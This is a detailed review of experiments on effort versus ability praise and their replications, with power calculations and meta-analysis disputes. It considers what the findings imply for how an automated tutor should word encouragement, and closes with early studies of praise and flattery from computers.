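A test with too few students can easily miss a real difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they count a difference as detected if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the wording had no effect. For two groups of equal size, a handy rule is:

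students needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 16 comes from the bell curve. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute error, gives 15.7.

A researcher needs only about 9 students per group to detect a difference of d = 1.35, but about 280 per group to detect one of d = 0.24, which is roughly what the largest later study found. A study with 40 students per group would almost certainly detect Mueller and Dweck's famous effect but would usually miss one of 0.24.

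### Three studies in Harbin

Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, tested 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13 in three studies. Study 1 followed Mueller and Dweck's procedure closely, using the same two sentences of praise and a planned failure on the second of three sets of matrix puzzles. According to the preprint, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, Study 1 included 190 children from a primary school in Harbin. It had no control group, so 95 children received each kind of praise.

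On the final set, the children praised for effort did slightly better. The difference had a p-value of 0.049 in the published paper and 0.064 in the preprint, which calls the effect marginal and estimates its size at 0.24 standard deviations. The two p-values are almost equally strong evidence, even though they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the eight measures of motivation and attribution taken from Mueller and Dweck showed an effect, and their average p-value was 0.48.

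Studies 2 and 3 added an active control, a comparison group that also gets a message, chosen to isolate one part of the treatment. Li and Bates thought that effort praise combines the idea that hard work pays off with the idea that ability can grow. So they told the children in the new group that nobody can change their basic ability, but that the children themselves work hard at hard problems, which is how people get hard things done. These children should do badly after a failure if believing in fixed ability is harmful, but well if hearing about hard work is what helps.

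In the published analysis, effort praise had no significant effect in either study, whether the final puzzles were moderately difficult or harder (p-values from 0.189 to 0.974). In the preprint's analysis of the easier puzzles in Study 3, however, children praised for effort beat those praised for intelligence by 0.26 standard deviations, and the active control group beat the intelligence-praise group by 0.36. This would suggest that mentioning hard work helps even when the speaker also says that ability is fixed, but the evidence is weak because the difference depends on the method of analysis.

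Dweck and Yeager published a reply in 2019. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked?* (2020), a sympathetic blog post, summarises their objections:

- Studies 2 and 3 had smaller groups than Study 1, and an analysis of all three studies together supports the original finding.
- The children hardly failed. On the difficult set, they scored nearly 2.5 standard deviations higher than Mueller and Dweck's children had.
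- The active control also mentioned effort, so it was a poor contrast to effort praise.
- Praising effort is not the same as teaching a growth mindset, so the results say little about mindsets.

The objection about group size is sound. The preprint reports that each study had about 85% power to detect an effect of 0.3, but by the rule above that would take nearly 180 children per group, and the studies had between 70 and 95. Li and Bates adjusted for the children's earlier scores, which makes a test more sensitive, but not enough to close that gap. The preprint's three estimates for the easier puzzles, weighted by precision, average 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.34. So Dweck and Yeager are right that the combined data favour effort praise, though the average effect is about one-seventh the size of the original.

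The objection that the failure was too mild is harder to judge. The experimenter told every child that they had done poorly, but a child who had solved most of the puzzles may not have believed it. The mention of effort in the active control was deliberate, and it doesn't affect the comparison between praise for effort and praise for intelligence.

### Vocational students in the Netherlands

In *The effects of praise for effort versus praise for intelligence*, Glerum, Loyens and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure with 108 students at a Dutch vocational school, who were 17 on average. They expected these students to benefit especially, because many had not done well enough to enter the general education track. All heard that they had a really high score and had solved at least 80% of the first puzzles. The experimenter then praised 39 for intelligence and 37 for effort, and added nothing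 for the other 32.

After the failure, the students praised for intelligence and those praised for effort did about equally well. From the first set of puzzles to the last, scores fell by 1.74 after intelligence praise and 1.30 after effort praise, a difference that was not significant. The control group's scores fell by 2.47, significantly more than the effort group's.

The other results fit the theory less well. In Mueller and Dweck's first study, ability praise led children to choose performance goals. In Glerum and colleagues' study, 76.9% of the students praised for intelligence chose the learning goal, compared with 59.5% of those praised for effort and about 31% of the control group. The researchers suggest that the amount of praise mattered more than its content, since both praised groups had heard an extra sentence.

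The students' explanations for their failure were also the opposite of what was expected. They divided a circle of 60 segments among possible causes, and those praised for intelligence gave more segments to lack of effort (11.95, compared with 7.54 after effort praise) and fewer to lack of ability. Students who have just been told they are smart may find it hard to blame their intelligence, and so blame something else. Glerum and colleagues also say the reversal could be a coincidence.

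### Puzzles over a video call

Bennett-Pierre and colleagues are the only researchers here who describe their experiment as preregistered, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They tested 150 American children aged seven and eight over Zoom, in five groups of 30. Two of the groups heard remarks about how easy the puzzle must have been, so only the other three are relevant to praise.

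The children solved two easy tangram puzzles, in which they fit seven pieces into a shape. After each, the experimenter told them, "You finished the puzzle!" Some also heard "You must be good at puzzles", and others heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle". The control group heard nothing more. The children then tried a much harder puzzle in the shape of a camel, and the experimenter stopped them after two minutes.

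The researchers measured persistence by averaging the answers to six questions, such as whether the child would choose an easy or a hard puzzle next and whether she wanted to try the camel puzzle again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.64 after process praise, 0.59 after person praise and 0.50 in the control group. In the planned comparison, the difference between the two kinds of praise was not significant (d = 0.22, p = 0.40). Children who had heard person praise rated themselves and the puzzles slightly higher after failing, but that difference was not significant either.

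In an exploratory comparison, students given process praise scored higher than students given no praise (d = 0.61, p = 0.022). But five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of ten can easily look significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, the p-value rose to 0.24. Students given person praise also scored higher than those given none, though not significantly (d = 0.41), so the data are about as consistent with a benefit from any friendly remark as with a benefit specific to process praise.

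Bennett-Pierre and colleagues had planned for a difference of 0.80 because an earlier experiment by Zentall and Morris had found one at least that large. Their software recommended 26 children per group, and the rule gives 25. They offer several explanations for not finding this difference. One failure may not have been enough to make children doubt themselves, and the experimenter told them only whether they had finished, not how well they had done. The task was also real, whereas most studies of younger children have used imaginary ones. *The Effects of Person Versus Performance Praise on Children’s Motivation* (Corpus and Lepper, 2007) also used real puzzles, and examined how the effects of praise depended on children's age and gender.

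The six questions may not all measure the same thing. Answers to one question only weakly predicted answers to another, and a noisy measure makes any real difference look smaller. But several of the questions came from earlier studies that had found large effects.

### Anxiety and excuses in Beijing

The next two experiments look much better for effort praise. In *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested 103 fifth graders in Beijing with matrix puzzles. Their control group heard only "You got [number of problems] right", so unlike Mueller and Dweck, they could compare praise with a plain report of the score.

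The researchers studied self-handicapping, which means creating or claiming an obstacle that can later excuse a failure. A student might put off revising, or tell her friends that exams make her nervous. The researchers took the children's reported anxiety as a sign of claimed obstacles, and spending little time on the final puzzles, which had no time limit, as a sign of created ones.

| Measure | Ability praise | Effort praise | No praise |
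|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after the praise, before the failure | 3.92 | 3.37 | 2.48 |
| Blamed low ability | 2.54 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| Blamed low effort | 3.08 | 3.97 | 3.10 |
| Blamed anxiety | 4.49 | 3.43 | 2.68 |
| Minutes spent on the final set | 2.98 | 3.82 | 3.86 |
| Puzzles solved, first set | 7.22 | 6.51 | 6.94 |
| Puzzles solved, final set | 7.32 | 7.54 | 8.06 |

Children praised for ability blamed low ability more than the others did, as Mueller and Dweck would predict, but they blamed anxiety far more. They also spent almost a minute less on the final set. Children praised for effort were more anxious than children who heard only their score, and they improved no more.

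Xing and colleagues report that the ability group improved by 0.11 puzzles and the effort group by 1.03, a significant difference. But the effort group had solved 0.71 fewer puzzles than the ability group before anyone praised them, which accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in improvement. Groups that start low by chance tend to catch up anyway. On the final set, the effort group led by only 0.22 puzzles, or about 0.18 standard deviations.

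The paper also has some careless reporting. For instance, the children rated the importance of ability and effort on a scale that supposedly ended at 5, but two group averages are above 5. The results on anxiety and time are large enough to take seriously, but someone should try to replicate them.

Across three tests with matrix puzzles, praise shifted children's explanations for failure as the theory predicts in Beijing (Xing and colleagues), shifted them the opposite way in the Netherlands and did not shift them in Harbin (Li and Bates). Culture can't easily explain why the Beijing and Harbin results differ, since both studies tested Chinese children of similar age with the same kind of puzzle. Familiarity with the puzzles can't easily explain it either, since some of the Beijing children had practised them in classes for the Mathematical Olympiad. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues also asked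 children why they had failed, and neither kind of praise changed the answers significantly compared with no praise. Together, these results give only weak support to the idea that wording affects performance by changing what students blame for failure.

### Throwing, balancing and trying again

At Ghent University, Galle, Haerens and colleagues (2020), in *Perseverance in Physical Education*, measured something simpler, namely how long children kept practising. They gave 176 Flemish children aged 9 to 13 some easy exercises in coordination and in handling objects. The children then heard one of three remarks:

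- "Well done"
- "Well done, you're very talented"
- "Well done, you tried really hard and I appreciate your effort"

The children then attempted exercises that were too hard for them, and the experimenter told them they had done "a whole lot worse than other children of your age". After that, they could stop, or practise an easy or a difficult version for up to three minutes.

Children praised for effort practised for 138 seconds on average, compared with 105 seconds for those praised for talent and 93 seconds for those who heard only "Well done". These differences were about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.49) and two-thirds of one (d ≈ 0.66), respectively. The effort group also chose harder exercises than the "Well done" group, but not significantly harder ones than the talent group. These effects did not depend on the children's skill.

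This is the best recent evidence that wording matters, because it comes from children's actual behaviour after they had good reason to feel they had failed. But the effort remark was longer and warmer than the others and told the children that the adult appreciated trying, so some may have kept going to please her. A fair comparison would have been "you're very talented and I appreciate your talent".

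### What the null results can rule out

A non-significant result doesn't show that the wording made no difference. The true effect may still be large in either direction, and the 95% interval shows how large. The table gives the difference after failure between effort (or process) praise and ability (or person) praise, calculated from the reported averages where the papers give no effect size. Positive numbers favour effort praise. The estimates for Li and Bates come from the preprint and refer to the easier puzzles. The last column shows the smallest effect each study had an 80% chance of detecting, according to the rule.

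| Study | Outcome | Students per group | Difference (d) | 95% interval | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bates, Study 1 | Puzzles solved | 95 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Li and Bates, Study 2 | Puzzles solved | 74 | 0.06 | −0.21 to 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Li and Bates, Study 3 | Puzzles solved | 70–71 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Glerum and colleagues | Change in puzzles solved | 37–39 | 0.25 | −0.20 to 0.70 | 0.65 |
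| Bennett-Pierre and colleagues | Persistence questions | 30 | 0.22 | −0.29 to 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Xing and colleagues | Puzzles solved | 35–37 | 0.18 | −0.28 to 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Galle and colleagues | Seconds of practice | 60–62 | 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.85 | 0.51 |

Every interval excludes 1.35, so praising children's effort does not generally have an effect that large. The studies by Glerum and colleagues and by Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, which are often counted as evidence against Mueller and Dweck, also exclude an effect of 0.80, but neither can exclude one of 0.2 or even 0.5.

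All seven estimates favour effort praise, and five of them lie between 0.18 and 0.26. Few are statistically significant, but their similarity suggests a small effect that most of the studies could not detect.

The claim that ability praise makes students avoid a challenge has held up worse than the claim about their scores. In Mueller and Dweck's Study 1, the two groups' choices of goal differed by 59 percentage points, a gap that even a small study should detect. But Li and Bates found no significant effect on goals with 190 children, and Glerum and colleagues found that more students chose a learning goal after intelligence praise than after effort praise.

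### "Yea!" and "Well done"

Automated tutors mostly give generic praise, so how "Great job!" compares with the alternatives matters more than how ability praise compares with effort praise. Morris and Zentall tested this with 95 kindergartners aged five and six, in groups of 17 to 20. The children imagined that a teacher had praised four of their drawings. Each group got one form of praise: "You are a good drawer", "You did a good job drawing", "Yea", a thumbs up or a high five. All the children then heard that two more of their drawings had mistakes, such as a cat without ears.

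After the mistakes, persistence averaged 0.43 out of 1 for the children called good drawers, 0.85 for those told they had done a good job and 0.87 for those who heard "Yea". Children praised with either gesture averaged slightly above 0.9. An eye tracker showed that the children called good drawers also looked at the mistakes more often, about 10.5 times compared with 5 to 7 in the other groups.

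Morris and Zentall suggest that children interpret praise in a helpful way when it doesn't include a reason. They asked 32 of the children what "Yea" meant. The most common answer was that the teacher was happy (42%), followed by "good job" (26%) and "good" (23%), and nobody mentioned a talent. On this evidence, a tutor that says "Great job!" to young children is unlikely to do them much harm.

But the result doesn't show that generic praise is as good as praise for hard work. The supposed effort praise, "You did a good job drawing", was another general compliment. With groups of about 20, a difference of half a standard deviation between the two could also have gone undetected. Without a group that heard no praise, the study can't show whether "Yea" helped.

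Older students responded less well to general compliments. In Ghent, the children who heard only "Well done" practised for the shortest time. In the Netherlands, the students who heard only that they had a really high score declined the most, and the effort group did about 0.6 standard deviations better. In both studies, effort praise had a larger advantage over a general compliment than over ability praise. In Mueller and Dweck's Study 1, by contrast, the results for the general compliment fell between those for effort praise and ability praise.

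These comparisons suggest that a tutor could help older children by adding a sentence about effort to "Well done". They don't show that the word "effort" made the difference, because the students in the control groups also heard less praise. And in Beijing, children who heard only their score improved as much as those praised for effort, so a tutor might do just as well by giving the score without praise.

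### The argument about mindset programmes

People who doubt Mueller and Dweck often point to a larger dispute about school programmes that teach a growth mindset. Two meta-analyses of these programmes, published in the same journal, reached different conclusions.

Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students’ Academic Achievement?*, conclude that positive results are "rare and possibly spurious". The average effect was 0.05. In their *Supplemental Online Materials*, they give two estimates corrected for unpublished results, 0.01 and 0.04, and rely on the lower one, which is not significant. In 94% of the programmes, the treatment and control groups differed in more than the lesson about mindset. Researchers with a known financial interest in the programmes were two and a half times as likely as others to report benefits.

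The other meta-analysis, by Burnette and colleagues, is more positive, and people often quote its effect of 0.14. According to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, that figure applies to the groups that the original researchers expected to benefit most, such as students with low grades, in programmes that schools carried out as planned. For other students the effect was 0.04. The two meta-analyses therefore give nearly the same result for the average student, and differ mainly on whether struggling students gain more.

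Tipton and colleagues re-analysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data with Burnette's method and reported a benefit for students at risk of low achievement. Macnamara and Burgoyne reply in *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* that Tipton and colleagues also changed information about 22 of the 63 studies, often without explanation. They add that the groups expected to benefit varied from study to study, and that researchers may have picked some of them after seeing the results. Yeager and Dweck (2020) argue in *What can be learned from growth mindset controversies?* that large studies, including preregistered replications and some run by third parties, justify confidence in the research.

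This doesn't settle whether praise for effort works, because mindset programmes teach students that ability can grow, and most contain no experiment on praise. Macnamara and Burgoyne excluded the study by Glerum and colleagues because praising students' effort doesn't teach them that ability can change. The programmes also combine the lesson with other advice. KQED's *Does growth mindset matter?* mentions encouragement to work hard, set goals and use strategies, any of which might help by itself. Programmes are also judged on whether they improve school achievement, but praise only on whether it affects students over the next few minutes.

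The dispute does matter for the claim that effort praise improves achievement over the years by giving children a growth mindset. If whole programmes that teach this mindset raise achievement by about 0.05, occasional remarks from a tutor are unlikely to raise it much more by changing children's mindsets. Li and Bates also found no relation between children's own mindsets and their school grades. But praise could still help a student through a difficult exercise without changing what she believes about intelligence.

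### How large the effect probably is

A weighted average of the seven comparisons in the table gives an effect of 0.23 in favour of effort praise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.35. Leaving out the physical exercises lowers the effect to 0.20. Using the harder puzzles in Li and Bates's Studies 2 and 3 instead of the easier ones lowers it to about 0.16. The studies measured different things, and there may be unpublished studies that found nothing, so the interval is narrower than it should be. The best guess is about 0.2, but the true figure could be close to zero.

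If the effect were d = 0.2, the average student praised for effort would do better than about 58% of students praised for ability. On Mueller and Dweck's puzzles, that would be a gap of about a third of a puzzle, whereas they found a gap of two. A researcher would need 400 students per group, more than four times as many as in any of these studies, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

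Small samples explain part of the difference from the original results. With 41 children per group, as in Mueller and Dweck's Study 1, an effect is significant only if it is at least 0.43. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result in the expected direction will be at least twice the true size. Their Study 5 found an effect of 0.74 with about 15 children per group, which is compatible with a true effect of 0.2. The effect of 1.35 in Study 1 is more than four standard errors from 0.2, which is too far to be compatible with it. Something about those children, the adults who tested them or the severity of the failure must have made the praise matter more, but no later study has identified what.

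## Which students praise can discourage

An average effect of about 0.2 could mean that effort praise helps nearly every student a little, or that it helps some students and sets others back. If it helped half of a class by 0.5 standard deviations and set the other half back by 0.1, the average would still be 0.2. Researchers have therefore looked at whether the effect of praise depends on a student's sex, age, beliefs about effort or self-esteem. In their experiments, people rather than software gave the praise.

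### Praise compared with a neutral "OK"

Unlike Mueller and Dweck, Corpus and Lepper included an unpraised group, which heard only "OK". They gave 93 American fourth and fifth graders six minutes of fairly easy tangram puzzles, and an experimenter commented on about every other puzzle a child finished. She then told every child they had scored 90%. In the three praise groups, she added "Wow! That's a really high score" and one more remark of the kind the child had heard during the puzzles.

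The next puzzles were extremely difficult. This time the experimenter announced a score of 60% and said it was not very good. Each child then ranked six gifts to take home, one of which was a tangram set. About three weeks later, a second experimenter pretended to have lost the rankings and asked for new ones. The table shows the girls' average preference for the tangrams. Higher numbers mean a stronger preference.

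| Feedback | Example | Girls, same day | Girls, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome praise | "Nice job on that one!" | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Process praise | "You must be concentrating hard!" | 5.08 | 4.83 |
| Neutral | "OK" | 4.63 | 3.71 |
| Person praise | "You must be good at puzzles!" | 3.58 | 3.50 |

On the first day, girls who had heard process praise ranked the tangrams about one standard deviation higher than girls who had heard person praise. Girls who had heard outcome praise ranked them equally high, and both differences from person praise were significant. Girls who had heard person praise also ranked the tangrams about 0.64 standard deviations lower than girls who had heard "OK", but the paper reports no significant difference between these two groups. With only about 11 girls per group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least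 1.2 standard deviations.

By the second ranking, the girls who had heard "OK" ranked the tangrams lower than before, almost as low as the person-praise group did. Person praise may have put girls off, as the first ranking suggests, or the other kinds of praise may have kept them interested, as the second suggests. The groups are too small to show which is right.

Among the 49 boys, feedback made no significant difference to either ranking. For both sexes, the type of feedback did not affect how long children spent on tangrams during five minutes of free play, how much they said they liked the puzzles, or how they explained their failure. Corpus and Lepper suspect that the children were tired of tangrams by then. They may be right, but an effect that appears on one measure out of several is more likely to be a fluke, and the second ranking is weak confirmation because the same girls made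 both.

Corpus and Lepper had predicted that girls would be more sensitive to praise than boys. They cite research in which women treated other people's evaluations as information about their ability, while men relied more on their own standards. They also note that tangrams resemble mathematics, so a remark about ability could have reminded girls of the stereotype that girls are worse at mathematics. In a 1989 experiment by Koestner and colleagues, effort praise motivated girls more and ability praise motivated boys more, though those children never failed. Corpus and Lepper warn against concluding that praise doesn't work on boys.

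Outcome and process praise worked best for the girls and made no detectable difference to the boys, so a tutor could use the same wording for both without knowing a student's sex.

### Younger children

Corpus and Lepper repeated the experiment using jigsaws with 76 four- and five-year-olds at a university nursery school. The children completed two puzzles and earned a star. They then failed at two more, which the researchers had made impossible by swapping some of the pieces. Immediately afterwards, the four groups did not differ in how much they liked the task, how good they thought they were at it or how long they played with puzzles.

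One to three weeks later, the researchers put the puzzles out in the children's classroom and watched through a one-way mirror. Children who had heard any kind of praise were more likely to play with the puzzles than children who had heard "OK", and they played for longer. Person praise seemed to help somewhat less than the other kinds. These results come from 48 children, in groups of 10 to 14.

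The researchers had expected this too, because young children tend to take remarks literally. A four-year-old who hears that she is good at puzzles may not reason that a later failure makes her bad at them. Kamins and Dweck's kindergartners, who were only about six months older, responded worse to person praise than to process praise, but they only role-played their failures. All of them were also praised, so person praise could still be better than none for five-year-olds.

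### When "You worked hard" means "You needed to"

Praising effort can imply that a pupil lacks ability, and this problem seems to grow as children get older. Barker and Graham (1987) showed children a successful pupil and asked how hard she had tried and how able she was. Lam, Yim and Ng (2008) report in *Is Effort Praise Motivational?* that the correlation between the two judgements, on a scale from −1 (one rises as the other falls) to 1 (they rise together), was 0.85 among five-year-olds, 0.24 among nine-year-olds and −0.79 among eleven-year-olds. The youngest children thought a hard worker must be clever, while the oldest thought a pupil who had to work harder for the same result must have less ability.

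Amemiya and Wang (2018) build their argument on this change in *Why Effort Praise Can Backfire in Adolescence*. A student who hears "You worked hard" can take it to mean that effort will improve her ability, or that she needs effort because she lacks ability. They think adolescents are more likely to hear the second meaning, because secondary schools often value innate ability above effort and adolescents are conscious of stereotypes about who has that ability. Amemiya told Education Week that Americans admire "effortless achievers" who just get mathematics (Sparks, 2018, *For Teenagers, Praising 'Effort' May Not Promote a Growth Mindset*). In the same article, the psychologist David Yeager says that teenagers told to try harder may wonder why other people don't have to.

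Amemiya and Wang's review explains earlier findings without a new experiment. Lam and colleagues tested the central idea directly with 43 seventh graders in Hong Kong. The students searched a grid of characters for hidden idioms, then read an article of about 800 words, supposedly as a comprehension exercise. Some read an argument that people with less ability need more effort, and the rest read an argument that effort increases ability. The experimenter then praised every student for working hard.

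Students who had read that effort makes up for low ability thought less of themselves after the praise (d = 0.79) and found the puzzle less interesting (d = 0.65). When they could choose another activity, 13 of 22 stayed with the same kind of puzzle, compared with 18 of 21 in the other group.

This fits the argument, but the experiment had no unpraised group. Reading in an article that hard work is a sign of low ability might lower the self-regard of any student who has just worked hard, praised or not. Even the group with the lower ratings stayed above the midpoint of both scales, so "less encouraged" may describe these students better than "discouraged".

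How a student interprets praise for effort depends on more than her age. Lam and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese children aged 7 to 15 still thought that harder workers were more able, although Lam's team also found wide differences between individual students in Hong Kong. In the Dutch experiment by Glerum and colleagues, students with an average age of 17 did better after effort praise than after a general compliment. There is reasonable evidence that a student's beliefs about effort affect how she interprets effort praise, but much less evidence that this praise harms teenagers as a group.

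### What praise for an easy sum implies

In the 1986 experiment by the German psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, the adult who was warmly praised took it as a bad sign, although nobody had mentioned effort. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a simple sum. Suppose two students both answer 7 + 5 = 12. The teacher says "Very good!" to the first student and nothing to the second. An onlooker might reason as follows:

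1. Both students gave the same answer, so the answer can't explain why only one got praise.
2. Teachers praise a success when it took effort, or when it was better than they expected.
3. A student who is good at arithmetic hardly needs to try to add 7 and 5, and nobody is surprised when she succeeds.
4. The teacher must therefore think that the first student is weak at arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about the second step. Meyer's explanation relies on effort, but Hofer (1985) argued that expectations are enough to explain the effect, and still found it after telling people that both students had tried equally hard. If Hofer is right, a tutor can't avoid the problem by replacing "You worked hard" with "Great job!"

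Many people, but far from all, make this inference. Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, gave 141 Germans aged 11 to 96 a story in which two students pass an easy test and fail a hard one. The teacher praises only one of them for passing and criticises only the other for failing. About 43% of readers concluded that the teacher thought the praised student less able, while 47% concluded the opposite. In several earlier studies, an average of 64% had drawn the first conclusion. Readers who thought the teacher liked one student better mostly concluded that the teacher thought the praised student more able.

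According to Kaspar and Stelz, children under nine don't draw the paradoxical conclusion, and an earlier study found that it became steadily more common between the ages of 13 and 18. In *Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards*, Miller and Hom (1997) asked 79 fourth, sixth and eighth graders about two children with the same test score. Those who understood that needing more effort to get the same score implies less ability rated the praised child lower in ability.

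Judging characters in a story is easier than noticing a slight to oneself, so these studies may overstate the effect in lessons. But Kaspar and Stelz also describe a twelve-lesson study by Tacke and Linder (1981). Students whose teachers did not praise them for answers from memory came to think better of their own memory, unlike students whose teachers praised the same answers.

With an automated tutor, what a student infers depends on how she thinks it treats other people. Say she thinks it equally likely that the tutor rates her as strong or weak. She also believes it would praise 7 + 5 = 12 from a weak student 80% of the time and from a strong student 20% of the time. Once it has praised her, the probability that it rates her as weak is:

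(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she instead believes that the tutor praises everyone 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.5. Indiscriminate praise is therefore less insulting than selective praise for easy work, but only because it gives her no information. A tutor's praise could still insult her if she learned that it varies with a student's race or disability label, as Tan and colleagues found in feedback on essays.

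### College students and written praise

College students' reactions to process praise can help test whether older students distrust all of it. In *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation*, Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus (2011) tested 111 students at a small American liberal arts college. The students looked for the word "Nina" hidden in drawings and received written feedback, as they would from a chatbot. After the first two drawings, one group read that they seemed to have put in a lot of effort and must be using effective strategies. Another group read that they were really good at this and must have a natural talent. A third group saw only their scores. On the last drawing, all the students learned that they had done worse than average.

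They then rated their interest and enjoyment on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Year of study | No praise | Person praise | Process praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.35 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| Second and third | 5.56 | 4.50 | 5.12 |
| Fourth | 4.83 | 5.43 | 6.18 |
| All students | 5.28 | 5.03 | 5.65 |

Overall, process praise left students more motivated than person praise did (d ≈ 0.72), but neither group differed significantly from students who received no praise. First-year students responded similarly to process praise, person praise and no praise. Person praise lowered motivation among second- and third-year students, and process praise raised it among fourth-year students.

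Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus suggest that fourth-year students have learned that difficult courses take effort for everyone, and that second-year students go through a slump. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. They combined the second and third years because those students had responded similarly, and the table's nine groups had only about a dozen students each. Praise also had no effect on how students explained their performance, or on whether they left an email address to receive more puzzles or their marked answers.

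The process praise mentioned both effort and strategy, which may be why it didn't backfire. In a 1987 experiment by Koestner and colleagues, college students worked longer on later puzzles after ability praise than after praise for effort alone, although they had not experienced any failure.

Another study suggests that person praise is the main problem. In *Is no praise good praise?* (2011), participants imagined succeeding at educational tasks and receiving person praise, process praise or no praise, and then imagined failing. After one failure, the person-praise group reacted worst, while the process-praise and no-praise groups did not differ significantly.

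### Low self-esteem and inflated praise

Eddie Brummelman and colleagues have found that praise may most easily hurt children with low self-esteem, the same children who adults may feel need it most. In one of their experiments from 2014, person praise made these children feel more ashamed after a failure, possibly because they already doubted their worth and took the failure as proof.

The strength of the praise can matter too. *Parental praise and children's exploration* summarises another of their 2014 experiments, in which children made a drawing. Some then read that a professional painter thought it was beautiful, others read that the painter thought it was "incredibly" beautiful, and the rest received no praise. Children with low self-esteem took on harder tasks after the modest compliment. After the inflated one, according to Corpus and Good, they tended to avoid a challenge, presumably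 because it set a standard they did not expect to meet again. By contrast, the modest compliment could lead children with high self-esteem to avoid difficult tasks.

The later experiment in *Parental praise and children's exploration* partly replicated this pattern. At a Dutch science museum, 202 children aged 8 to 12 wore virtual-reality headsets and tried 60 times to copy a line with a controller, without seeing what they drew. After each attempt they learned only whether it had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent told them over headphones that they had done well, that they had done incredibly well, or just that they were halfway. The researchers measured how much the children changed their movements after a failure, which they took as a sign of exploring new ways to succeed.

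Modest praise made children with low self-esteem explore more than no praise did, and made children with high self-esteem explore less. The study's estimates imply that, compared with no praise, modest praise made children one standard deviation below average in self-esteem vary their movements by about 0.3 cm more, and children one standard deviation above average by about 0.4 cm less. Modest praise made no reliable difference for children between those two points, a range that would include most children. The task was too short to show whether exploring more led to better drawing.

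Inflated praise had no detectable effect on exploration at any level of self-esteem. The evidence that inflated praise does harm is therefore less consistent than the evidence that it doesn't help.

Even so, adults often give inflated praise. *Parental praise and children's exploration* cites research in which about a quarter of parents' praise was inflated and children with lower self-esteem received more of it. Corpus and Good describe the result as a downward spiral. Say a girl mutters that her drawing is ugly. Her father, wanting to cheer her up, calls it the most amazing drawing he has ever seen. She doubts she can do it again, so next time she copies something easy or doesn't draw at all. She gets less practice and her confidence stays low, so her father praises her even more. Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016), in *The Praise Paradox*, call this kind of explanation a transactional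 model, because the child and the adult's praise influence each other.

### One tutor for every age

These findings come from studies of praise given by people, so applying them to an AI tutor is an inference. None of the experiments tested whether students read the same meaning into praise from software, and a student who thinks a program has no opinion of her may infer nothing from its praise.

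If students respond to software as they do to people, avoiding person praise is the safest rule for a tutor that serves all ages. Preschoolers lose nothing by it, since other kinds of praise worked at least as well for them, and older girls, some college students and children with low self-esteem could benefit. A rule to praise effort whenever possible is harder to apply across ages. A five-year-old who counts to 12 on her fingers may be delighted to hear that she worked hard, but a fifteen-year-old who takes two seconds to subtract 5 from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20 may wonder why the tutor thought it was hard for her.

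Such routine steps make up much of what a tutor sees, and most of them need no praise. The tutor can confirm a step by saying "Yes, 3x = 15", which doesn't suggest that anyone expected the student to get it wrong. It can still praise students' effort after a problem that required it.

Adjusting praise to a student's self-esteem would be much harder. A tutor rarely has a good measure of it, and modest praise had small, opposite effects on the least and most confident children. But a designer can at least keep the tutor from inflating praise the way the father in the example did. When a student types "I'm terrible at maths" and then solves an equation, a chatbot instructed to be supportive might well answer "That's absolutely incredible!" The evidence from children suggests that "You did that well" would be a better reply.

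## Whether encouragement from a machine is believed and improves learning

How people respond to praise depends partly on who gives it. A student may care what her teacher thinks of her but doubt that a chatbot thinks anything of her. If so, "You found your own way to check that" may help her less coming from software than from a teacher, and "You're so smart" may also do less harm.

The case for an encouraging tutor depends on whether students respond to encouragement from software and learn more as a result. Researchers have studied how students respond since the 1990s. Fewer experiments have tested the effect on learning, and most of them changed something else along with the encouragement.

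### Computers that flatter

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer. Some received sincere praise, and others received flattery, meaning compliments they knew were unrelated to their work. The comparison group received "generic feedback", which is not the same as generic praise.

People who received flattery reported a better mood than the comparison group, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise, so a compliment from a machine can apparently please people even when they have good reason to ignore it.

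Participants reported all of these outcomes themselves. Flattery made people think they had done better, which could be a drawback in a lesson, because the student who wrote x = 25/3 needs to find out that she is wrong. The experiment was also small, with about 14 people per group. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a sizable difference between how people respond to sincere praise and to flattery.

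### Praise at face value

Meyer, Mittag and Engler found in a 1986 experiment that people who received warm praise from teachers for an easy task usually took it as a sign that the teachers thought little of their ability. Mishra repeated the experiment with computers in place of the teachers in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (2006). People still responded to praise and blame, but they took both at face value. They seemed unwilling to think as hard about the intentions behind a computer's remarks as people had about a teacher's.

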